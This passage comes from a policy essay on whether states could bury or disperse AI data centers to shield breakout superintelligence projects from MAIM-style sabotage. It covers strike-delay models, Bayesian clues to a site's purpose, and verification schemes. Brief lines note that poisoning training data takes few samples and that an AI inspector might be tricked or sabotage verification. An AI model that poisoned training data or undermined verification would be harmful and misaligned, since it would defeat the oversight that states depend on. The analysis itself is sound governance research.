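A cavern of that size could also hold a lot of computing power. Epoch AI expects the 92-megawatt site in Narvik to have the equivalent of 265,000 H100 chips by the end of 2026. With the same chips, 80 megawatts would support about 230,000 H100 equivalents. That is a fifth of Colossus 2 in Memphis, but nearly three times what Cottier and Bye estimated for Huawei's campus at Horinger. A state with access to the best chips could therefore put a project of national importance in an existing mine, but the project would be smaller than the largest in the world.

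The data center a project needs is also shrinking. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a training run that needs a gigawatt today would fit into Lefdal's 80 megawatts in a little over two years. In just over four years it would need only 10 megawatts, roughly the size below which satellites can no longer reliably find data centers. Better chips would shorten both times.

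A buried site may still be too small to develop superintelligence, because the most advanced models keep getting larger and the site would always be some years behind those on the surface. But if AI systems began improving their own algorithms quickly, a modest cavern might be enough. A rival can reasonably doubt that anyone will bury the largest training site in the next few years and still worry about smaller buried sites in the 2030s.

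### What stays outside the rock

Almost all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. Removing one gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would require pumping about 24 tonnes of water every second, the flow of a small river. Lefdal cools its much smaller load with cold fjord water, which passes through 12 heat exchangers with a combined capacity of 90 megawatts, but few mountains have a fjord beside them.

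Most buried sites would depend on power lines and cooling equipment at the surface, which a rival could attack without penetrating the rock. An owner could put generators underground, but they would still need fuel, air and a way to release exhaust. The surface equipment would also make the site easy to find, since a data center that uses a gigawatt needs a large substation and gives off a great deal of heat.

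Burial would still help protect the chips. Yandex says its supercomputers survived the fire at Sasovo, but an owner cannot count on that. Replacing tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips takes much longer than repairing a power connection. A buried site that lost power would stop working for weeks or months and then start again. That delay could ruin a breakout in a close race, although the owner would keep most of its investment.

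Uranium enrichment was easier to put underground than a gigawatt data center would be. The centrifuges at Fordow needed far less electricity, and a plant that makes enough material for a bomb or two a year could fit in two halls. Iran's success in protecting the plant for 15 years is therefore weak evidence that a state could do the same for a gigawatt data center.

Burying a data center does not protect it from an employee who works inside or a hacker who gets in through the network. Harris and Harris, who want a secure American superintelligence project, worry about malicious code hidden in Chinese-made components, insiders recruited by foreign intelligence services and AI companies that value speed over security. A project housed in a tunnel would still have all of these problems.

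*AI Sovereignty* (2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, adds supply chains and public opinion to the list of weak points. A hostile state could inflame local anger at a data center or at the power and water projects it needs. Corrupting a model's training data may also take little effort, as Help Net Security explains, because researchers have found that the number of poisoned samples required stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The Maryland and Sandia model is qualitative, so it does not estimate how much any of these methods would slow a project.

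### How long strikes would delay a project

The value of hardening also depends on how much damage it would prevent. A 2026 quantitative model estimates how far physical attacks on American or Chinese computing capacity would set back each country's progress toward superintelligence.

The model uses effective compute, which combines a country's chips with the efficiency of its algorithms. A developer that halves the operations needed to train a given AI system doubles its effective compute. The modeler first chose the amount of effective compute needed for milestones such as a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, using benchmarks from the AI Futures Project. The modeler then estimated each country's hardware from a forecast of global chip growth and Epoch AI's data on large sites. The pace of algorithmic progress came from another AI Futures Project model and depends partly on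 hardware, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

China starts with about 14% of the world's computing power. The modeler lowered this to 9% by the time of a strike, assuming the United States would partly cut off China's access to foreign chips through imports, smuggling and remote use.

The modeler then removed part of a country's capacity at a chosen date and measured how much later it reached each milestone.

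| Attack | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| One round of strikes that destroys 50–90% of existing capacity | Very little delay, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones |
| Attack on chip production alone | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect once the defender has installed most of the chips it needs |
| Both together | A similar peak, and the attack stays effective until later in the project |
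| Both together, followed by the destruction of 90% of new capacity every month | The longest delay |

Across these scenarios the delay is roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, it never exceeds three years. This weakens the case for MAIM, because an attack would gain the least time in that final year, when a state would have the best evidence of a breakout. An earlier attack would cause a longer delay, but few governments would risk war before they could see the danger.

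The defender can recover faster by pooling its remaining chips. In one version of the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving chips, and 90% of all new ones, to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses all its chips for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and chip production. If the attacker hit only chip production, the leading developer could have more computing power than it would have had in peacetime, because before the attack it had to share the country's chips with competitors and customers.

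The results depend heavily on the modeler's assumption that the defender keeps to its building schedule whatever it costs. The modeler notes that private investors and insurers would probably be scared off. Unless the government replaced their money, the delay would be longer. The model leaves out killing researchers, hacking, economic pressure, and the possibility that the attacked government would give in. Forecasts of how quickly AI will speed up its own research are also very uncertain, and slower progress in algorithms would make lost chips matter more.

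### Replacement and dispersal against concrete

An example with invented numbers shows why the first kind of attack achieves so little. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing capacity, and that total triples every year. Suppose also that its chip factories survive a strike and it still buys as many new chips as it had planned.

| Owner's situation | Capacity just after the strike date | One year later | Two years later |
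|---|---|---|---|
| No strike, surface sites | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Strike destroys 90% | 10 | 210 | 810 |
| Protection halves the damage, so the strike destroys 45% | 55 | 255 | 855 |
| No strike, but every new site goes underground and opens two years late | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Just after a strike destroys 90% of its chips, the country is about two years behind schedule. A year later it is only four months behind, because most of its chips are new. Protection that halved the damage would cut that four-month delay to about two months. Burying every new site would leave the country far worse off than the strike would, even if nobody attacked.

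In a race, a country that builds quickly and replaces its losses gets more protection than one that delays construction to build underground. But if an attacker kept destroying new data centers as they opened during a long campaign, replacement would fail, and sites that could survive repeated attacks would be much more valuable. Such a campaign would be extremely dangerous for either superpower to wage against the other.

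Dispersal protects a project by making it harder to destroy everything at once. For example, an attacker might have a 50% chance of destroying a project housed entirely in one hardened gigawatt site. If the owner instead spread the same capacity evenly over ten unprotected sites and the attacker could destroy four, 600 megawatts would survive. Copies of the model's weights would also survive, since they fit on ordinary storage drives that the owner can keep anywhere.

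Dispersing a project means more employees and more places for a saboteur to get in, and training one very large model across distant sites requires fast connections between them. But automated AI research would consist largely of many AI systems running separate experiments, which an owner could divide among sites far more easily than a single training run. The activity that MAIM's supporters most want to deter may therefore be one of the easiest to disperse.

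A dispersed project would also look ordinary. Large cloud companies already operate many data centers, and the United Arab Emirates turned to dispersal after Iran's attacks. A rival that watched mainly for hardened sites could miss a project that was safer from missiles than any bunker because it was spread across 20 plain buildings.

Hardening would help a breakout project most near its end. If a state were a few months from superintelligence, a strike might delay it by up to three years, and a shield that held for those few months would prevent that delay. The state could house only the final stage in a small cavern instead of burying all its capacity, but it would have to start digging years earlier and guess correctly how much computing power that stage would need.

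The model also suggests that hardening would matter more in China than in the United States. According to the model, a Chinese strike on American computing is almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy many more targets with armed forces less able to operate overseas. A strike would also damage China's own chip supply, since many of its chips come from the same factories as America's. Hardening a data center in Texas would therefore take little away from Beijing. An American strike on China would be very difficult too, but China has far fewer chips and only a handful of very large sites, so each site matters more, and hardening one in Inner Mongolia might remove a real American option.

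An attack could also produce the fortified project that the attacker feared. The modeler expects an attacked country to move its leading AI work into dispersed, hardened facilities under military or intelligence control. Those facilities would look much more like a breakout project than the commercial sites they replaced.

### Whether sabotage could stop a project anyway

Missiles are only one way to sabotage a project. Delaney also considered other ways in a December 2025 review of the debate. The 25% chance mentioned earlier, that MAIM works as its supporters describe, comes from that review.

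Hardening matters mainly because it could affect whether the United States would back down after an attack. Delaney lists hardened underground data centers and training spread over several sites as ways for the United States to keep racing while under attack. But Delaney also notes that American computing is still very concentrated and that defending it would take so much time and money that China might catch up, which is consistent with the calculations for burying data centers.

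Delaney also describes sabotage that would work however deep the project was buried. China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or simply claim that it had. American commanders might then refuse to trust the model with military work, and without that work a lead in AI would not bring dominance. A false claim would be easy to make and hard to disprove, although China would lose credibility if engineers repeatedly searched and found nothing.

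The United States could back down for reasons unrelated to damage. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI program. Both countries could then gain from a deal. But Delaney warns that leaders might see concessions as weakness, or dismiss Chinese threats because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

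Delaney's 25% figure covers only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If the strike model is right, one round of missile strikes on the largest data centers might not cause even that much delay. Delaney's 60% estimate that the United States would back down rests partly on the expectation that a determined China could sabotage American AI fairly effectively without nuclear weapons. A Chinese missile campaign looks close to infeasible, and RAND's researchers also doubt that either country could hit enough targets. Most of that sabotage would therefore have to come from hackers and insiders, and concrete does not protect against either.

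Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, because they want MAIM to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable, rather than prevent superintelligence forever. A delay of one to three years could be valuable if governments used it to negotiate. The strike model's author doubts that they would, since a country that had just lost its data centers to missiles would be unlikely to agree to share control of AI with the attacker.

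## Telling the two purposes apart

A rival that finds a large new data center wants to know whether it could stop the work there by force, and whether it has any reason to. The site's location and construction help a good deal with the first question but much less with the second. Analysts have some better clues to the site's purpose, and governments could agree on ways to make that purpose easier to check, though every proposal so far faces a serious obstacle.

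### Location and hardening together

Remote siting and hardening are separate choices, so a site can fall into any of four groups.

| | Unprotected | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| **Near a city** | A rival could destroy the site with conventional missiles, but would probably kill many civilians | A rival would need heavier weapons or more of them, which would put civilians at the greatest risk |
| **Far from cities** | A rival could strike most easily, and few civilians would die | A rival might fail to destroy the chips, and few civilians would die in a conventional attack |

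Distance from cities mainly changes how many bystanders a strike would harm, while hardening changes whether the strike would work. Colossus 2, in its Memphis warehouse, is urban and unhardened. MAIM's supporters want large data centers to be remote and unhardened. Fordow, inside a mountain outside Qom, is the closest historical match for a remote, hardened data center, though it held centrifuges. No one seems to have built a hardened gigawatt site in a city.

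The low risk to civilians in the bottom right cell depends on the weapon. Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks includes tactical nuclear strikes, and a government might be more willing to consider these against an isolated mountain than against a suburb. But a nuclear weapon that explodes close enough to the ground to reach a bunker also produces a lot of fallout, which could drift over distant towns.

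Remoteness is weak evidence of an owner's purpose, because an owner who accepts MAIM, an owner who wants a mountain to dig into, and an ordinary company looking for power and land would all build far from cities. A rival will learn more from whether the owner hardens the site, though how much more depends on how many ordinary companies also harden theirs.

### What a rival should conclude from each feature

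Suppose 100 of 1,000 large data centers serve breakout projects. A rival that knows nothing else about a site should put the chance that it serves one at 10%. In this example, 90% of the breakout sites are remote and 40% are buried, compared with 67% and 2% of ordinary sites. The 67% is the share of planned US data centers that the Pew Research Center found in rural areas, which is a rough proxy for remoteness. The other numbers are illustrative.

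| What the rival learns about a site | Breakout sites that match | Ordinary sites that match | Chance that the site serves a breakout project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| It is remote | 90 | 603 | About 13% |
| It is underground, in peacetime | 40 | 18 | About 69% |
| It is underground, after a war has led 20% of ordinary owners to bury | 40 | 180 | About 18% |

A remote location should barely change the rival's view of a data center's purpose, because most ordinary sites are rural too. Burying a site in peacetime should change that view a great deal, but most of this effect disappears if a war multiplies the number of buried ordinary sites by ten.

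The 20% figure is invented, but ordinary owners do respond to war in this way. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, links the Emirati plan for smaller, hardened sites to Iran's threat. But the change is probably regional. Drone attacks in the Gulf and Russia should make burial look more normal there, and a rival would be wrong to apply the wartime figure to a site in Montana or Inner Mongolia.

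Burial also has military uses unrelated to breakout. Traysar, which builds underground infrastructure for the US military, has joined with the edge-computing company Armada to put AI hardware underground, according to a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026). (Edge computing puts small data centers close to their users.) Traysar's drilling rig is mounted on a truck. Anything a truck can bury quickly is presumably far too small to train a leading model, so analysts should not count such units when estimating how often large data centers go underground.

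The 69% depends on the rival's guesses. If the rival had started with a suspicion of 1% instead of 10%, finding a buried site in peacetime would raise it only to about 17%. The 40% estimate for breakout projects may also be too high, because burying a large site could take years that a breakout project does not have. If the rival started at 10% but only 10% of breakout projects went underground, finding a buried site in peacetime would raise its suspicion to about 36%. In wartime, the same finding would lower its suspicion to about 5%, because ordinary owners would then be more likely than breakout projects to bury their sites.

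A rival that knows a site is inside a mountain or old mine learns almost nothing more from its remoteness, because most mountains and old mines are far from cities. The choices to build remotely and to bury a site are therefore probably not independent, so a rival should not simply add the two clues together. Even if the choices were independent, seeing both would raise its suspicion only to about 75%, compared with 69% for burial alone.

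Even in the peacetime example, 60 of the 100 breakout projects stay on the surface, so a rival that watched only for tunnels would miss most of them. Seeing an ordinary-looking warehouse would lower its suspicion of a breakout project only from 10% to about 6%.

### Protection against whom

Hardening can mean anything from a better fence to a cavern, so an analyst can learn more by asking which attacker a measure could stop than by asking whether a site is hardened. The next table adds information security, which satellite images cannot show.

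| Protection | Attackers it is suited to | What a superpower could still do | Who would ordinarily want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards, screens around key equipment | Thieves, saboteurs on foot | Almost anything | Nearly every owner |
| Nets, jamming, drone interceptors, thicker roofs | Cheap drones | Fire hypersonic or other heavy missiles | Owners within range of a hostile drone force |
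| Deep burial with backup power | Drones, most conventional missiles | Drop bunker-busting bombs, hit power lines and cooling | Owners in a serious war, owners who already have a mine |
| Partitioned networks, one-way data links | Spies and hackers, up to the strongest states | Use physical force | Owners of military secrets or very valuable models |

A rival should worry most when a data center has more protection than its owner needs against threats from anyone else. Concrete thick enough to resist missiles would be excessive in this sense in Texas, but drone nets in the Gulf would not.

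A site's protection rarely matches the threat its owner fears exactly, because the available space may provide more protection than the owner needs. Norway's Lefdal data center lies deep inside a mountain because it occupies a former mine, and stopping a drone takes much less rock. Blasting a new cavern at great cost is a clearer sign than moving into an existing one that the owner fears a powerful attacker.

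RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a kind of site that could trouble a rival without any concrete. RAND's researchers want sites that protect trained AI models from the most advanced hostile states, a standard that security specialists call Security Level 5. Their design has three main parts:

- It divides the system into strictly separate partitions, so that an intruder in one does not automatically reach the others.
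- It connects them with data diodes, which are devices that let data flow in only one direction.
- It uses formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as designed.

The software stays fixed, the site has few outside connections, and only a few people can enter. RAND accepts that these limits make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and argues that builders could start now with proven technology.

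This design should partly reassure a rival, because the sites are for inference and their fixed software would seriously hinder a project that had to keep changing its models. But automated AI research would also consist largely of inference, with thousands of copies of finished models working as researchers. A state could run those copies in a secure inference site and train their successors elsewhere, although the site's limited connections would slow the exchange. A rival could not rule this out, because the design exists to keep foreign intelligence services from seeing inside.

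None of this would stop a missile, so a state could build a site that is nearly closed to spies but still easy to bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this combination very unstable.

MAIM needs much weaker security than RAND's design aims for. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to dangerous AI development. They argue that a standoff in which states deter each other by sabotage largely requires security at major AI projects to be strong enough to keep models from non-state actors such as terrorists, but weak enough for other countries to see a project's progress and sabotage it.

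It would be difficult to hit the range between the two limits on purpose. A software flaw that lets Chinese intelligence into an American data center will also let in a criminal who discovers or buys it. Barnett and Scher leave open how a state could expose its projects to sabotage "by the right actors". They also say states might run out of sabotage methods, since each attack uses one up and prompts the victim to improve its defenses.

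For now, companies may be within the range, or even below it, without trying. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report that draws on 21 experts, data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The report adds that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. It recommends closing these gaps, as almost any government adviser would, but closing them would leave MAIM with fewer ways to work.

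Physical protection can more easily stop weaker attackers while leaving a rival superpower's options almost unchanged, because their weapons differ so much. Terrorists can buy drones but not hypersonic missiles. An owner could add nets, guards and a stronger roof to keep out nearly everyone except a major military. This compromise would suit sites in Texas or Guizhou, but not in the Emirates, which has to plan for Iranian missiles as well as drones.

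### Secrecy, timing and the choice of what to shield

Secrecy was one of the better clues in the nuclear cases, particularly when a site's capacity did not fit its stated use. For data centers, an analyst can check whether the owner has named its customers, whether the power supply fits the number of chips it admits to buying, and whether the site appears in ordinary records such as permits. Many harmless owners fail some of these tests, because companies hide their plans from competitors and armed forces keep most of their work secret. A site that a government denies having is far more suspicious than one it refuses to discuss.

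Timing helps when there is an attack to compare it with. The Emirates and Russia turned to hardening after drones had hit data centers, as a frightened ordinary owner would. The motive is less clear when an owner hardens a site before any visible threat. Prudence can explain that choice, since IAPS points out that building security features in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later. So a well-advised company and a breakout project might both harden early.

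A change in how the owner uses its chips would be more revealing. For example, a company might begin hardening a campus and, within a few months, cut off its customers to free chips for its own research. This would be expensive for the company, and it is what the leading developer does in the strike model described earlier, once its government concentrates the country's chips under the developer's control. Millions of customers would notice, so a rival would hardly need spies to find out. But the cutoff might come late, and a state with enough spare chips could avoid it.

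A rival could also look at which sites the owner shields. An owner worried about its business would presumably protect the servers that answer customers and hold their data, since losing those costs money immediately. A breakout project would shield the chips used for training and automated research, and might leave the chatbot servers exposed. Russia's official ranking puts sites that support government services first, which follows the first pattern.

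The clue is weaker than it looks, because outsiders can seldom tell training sites from inference sites. Companies also have an ordinary reason to protect training hardware, which is often their most expensive and least replaceable property. Yandex moved its supercomputers to more secure places after Ukraine's strikes, even though nobody thinks it is close to building superintelligence.

Each of these clues would therefore change a rival's estimate moderately, and a careful analyst would combine several. If they all supported the same conclusion, the case could be strong. However, a breakout project that knew what its rivals were looking for could fake most signs of a harmless purpose, except perhaps a large number of paying customers.

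### Declarations and limits on fortification

Governments could also reduce the guesswork by agreement. The simplest step would be for each state to declare the location, owner and power capacity of each of its large data centers and to keep a registry of its AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations.

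Registering new chips should be feasible because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms make the special memory those processors need. A government or inspector could follow each new chip from the factory to its data center.

The main obstacle is checking that nobody has left anything out. Of about 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the rest but still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They conclude that no one can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. The upper end of that range is larger than Huawei's Horinger campus.

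Declaring a data center would also not settle what it is for. Iran declared Fordow in 2009, and the argument over its purpose continued for years. A complete list would show a rival where the data centers are, which would help an attacker too, but not what the computers were doing.

States could instead agree not to fortify data centers, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Barnett and Scher suggest banning data centers in bunkers or on submarines. States could check much of this by satellite. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that arms control treaties from the 1970s onward allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and forbade interference with those satellites.

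A ban would also make a buried site stronger evidence of a breakout project. Suppose it cut burial by ordinary owners from 2% to 0.5%, while breakout projects ignored it. In the earlier example, finding a buried site would then raise a rival's suspicion to about 90%. The ban would also be easy to accept now, while hardly anyone has a large buried site to give up.

A ban on fortifying data centers would be hard to agree on because the countries most interested in fortifying have enemies who would not be party to it. The United States and China could perhaps promise each other not to bury data centers. The Emirates could not safely join them while Iran threatens its sites, and Russia will not join while Ukrainian drones are hitting its own sites. An exception for states under attack would be reasonable, but it would also cover a superpower in a war over Taiwan, when the ban would matter most.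 A narrower rule could forbid only deep burial, the protection that rivals fear most, and still let owners use nets, interceptors and thicker roofs to stop cheap drones.

### Looking inside

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to observe each other's AI projects in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002 and let its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, and China never joined.

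Planes would add fairly little to satellites. They can photograph details a few centimeters across and look at a building from the side, but they see only the outside, and a state can refuse them its airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Overflights could help enforce a ban on burying data centers, but they could not show whether a surface site was serving customers or training a new model.

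Telling the two purposes apart would require inspectors to enter the site. On-site inspection is possible now and has a long record in nuclear arms control, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But it takes many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest checks, which would combine surprise visits, destructive testing of sample hardware, and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

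An agreement to allow inspections does not ensure that they happen. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which that state cannot refuse. Scher notes that no government has used this power. Governments may fear retaliatory demands, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

An owner's reaction to a request for inspection would itself be evidence. In the peacetime example, 40 of the 58 buried sites are breakout projects. If 90% of ordinary owners would admit inspectors but only 20% of breakout projects would, acceptance would reduce the rival's suspicion from 69% to about 33% before any inspection, and refusal would raise it to about 95%. The 90% and 20% figures are also invented. A military site with ordinary secrets might refuse as readily as a breakout project, in which case refusal would be much weaker evidence.

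Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspection. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this reasoning is circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage over a violation it cannot detect without the inspections it hopes to win by the threat. Otherwise it would have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, which would look like blackmail. The objection is a good one for secret projects but weaker for a visible gigawatt campus, which a rival could demand to inspect because of its size.

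### Inspection by machine

Owners also fear that foreign inspectors would leave with trade or military secrets. Software could reduce that risk. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was creating a destabilizing new model. Its memory could then be wiped, unlike a human inspector's.

Some of the technology needed for this already works. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. Everyone could trust the result without revealing their data. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields a calculation from outsiders.

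Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sketches a system for rival states that would fit onto existing data centers. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Simple devices on the network cables record what goes into and out of the AI servers.
2. The rival receives only a short code computed from each record. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but the owner cannot alter the record later without the mismatch showing.
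3. The owner keeps the full records on its own premises.
4. The rival picks some records at random, and the owner feeds them into a sealed set of computers that both sides have inspected.
5. Those computers rerun the work and give an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as whether the site ran only approved models.

Random checks can be powerful because a cheater has to avoid detection every time. As an illustration, if the rival checked 1% of jobs and a secret project needed 500 forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one would be over 99%, provided that the computers could reliably recognize forbidden jobs. This is why Cankaya thinks light sampling could deter a state that wants to cheat. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a related approach that monitors the link between a whole data center and the outside world. This approach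 does not require a chip that both sides trust.

Such a system could distinguish serving customers from training a new model, which cannot be determined from a site's hardened construction. It would work equally well on a buried site, so the owner could keep its protection against drones and still show what the computers were doing.

The main obstacle is that neither side could trust the tools used for checking. Harack warns that companies designed confidential computing for commercial use, not to resist the United States or China, and suggests that rival states do the most sensitive checks in a neutral data center that both oversee. Scher raises a similar problem with AI reviewers, since inspectors would have to confirm that the right review took place every time and that the AI was competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the process.

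Cankaya adds that false alarms could wreck an agreement. A record that fails to match might mean cheating, or a cosmic ray might have flipped one bit in a chip. The agreement would soon collapse if states treated every error as a violation, but excusing every error would let cheats pass off violations as errors. The system also needs guards, cameras and regular inspections of the cables at the site. Installing a rival's equipment would be especially hard in a data center built to RAND's standard, with hardly any outside connections, even if the center's work were harmless.

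### Clearer red lines

Inspectors also need to know what they are looking for. According to MIRI, a red line can deter a state only if the state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and its rival can explain the line in advance and detect a crossing.

Dan Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as one such line, but MIRI thinks it fails these tests. Like other critics of MAIM, MIRI argues that progress can be too gradual for any single step to justify an attack, and that a recursion could leave rivals too little time to respond. It adds that developers themselves cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and that new techniques can make a model considerably more capable after training. Capability tests are also an uncertain basis for a line, because AI was still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure it in 2026, according to MIRI's *Summary*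 (2026).

MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Rivals could monitor both, since few factories make the chips and satellites can find the largest sites. Hardening would then matter less as a signal, because a site with too many chips would cross the line whether it was in a warehouse or a mountain. A ban on burial alone would miss the 60 breakout projects in the earlier example that stayed on the surface.

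Setting a strict limit early would have major drawbacks. MIRI concedes that an early limit would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and companies have already built data centers that a strict limit would probably forbid. These drawbacks matter less to MIRI, which wants a halt anyway, than to a government whose economy depends on those data centers. Supporters of limits also disagree widely about where to set them. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals to ban training above a specific amount of computation, and the strictest limit is 1,000 times lower than the loosest.

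Any number would also need regular revision, because training a model of a given ability takes less and less computing power. Each time the number was lowered, the rules would cover smaller sites, including some that satellites cannot reliably find, and inspectors would again have to worry about what was inside ordinary buildings.
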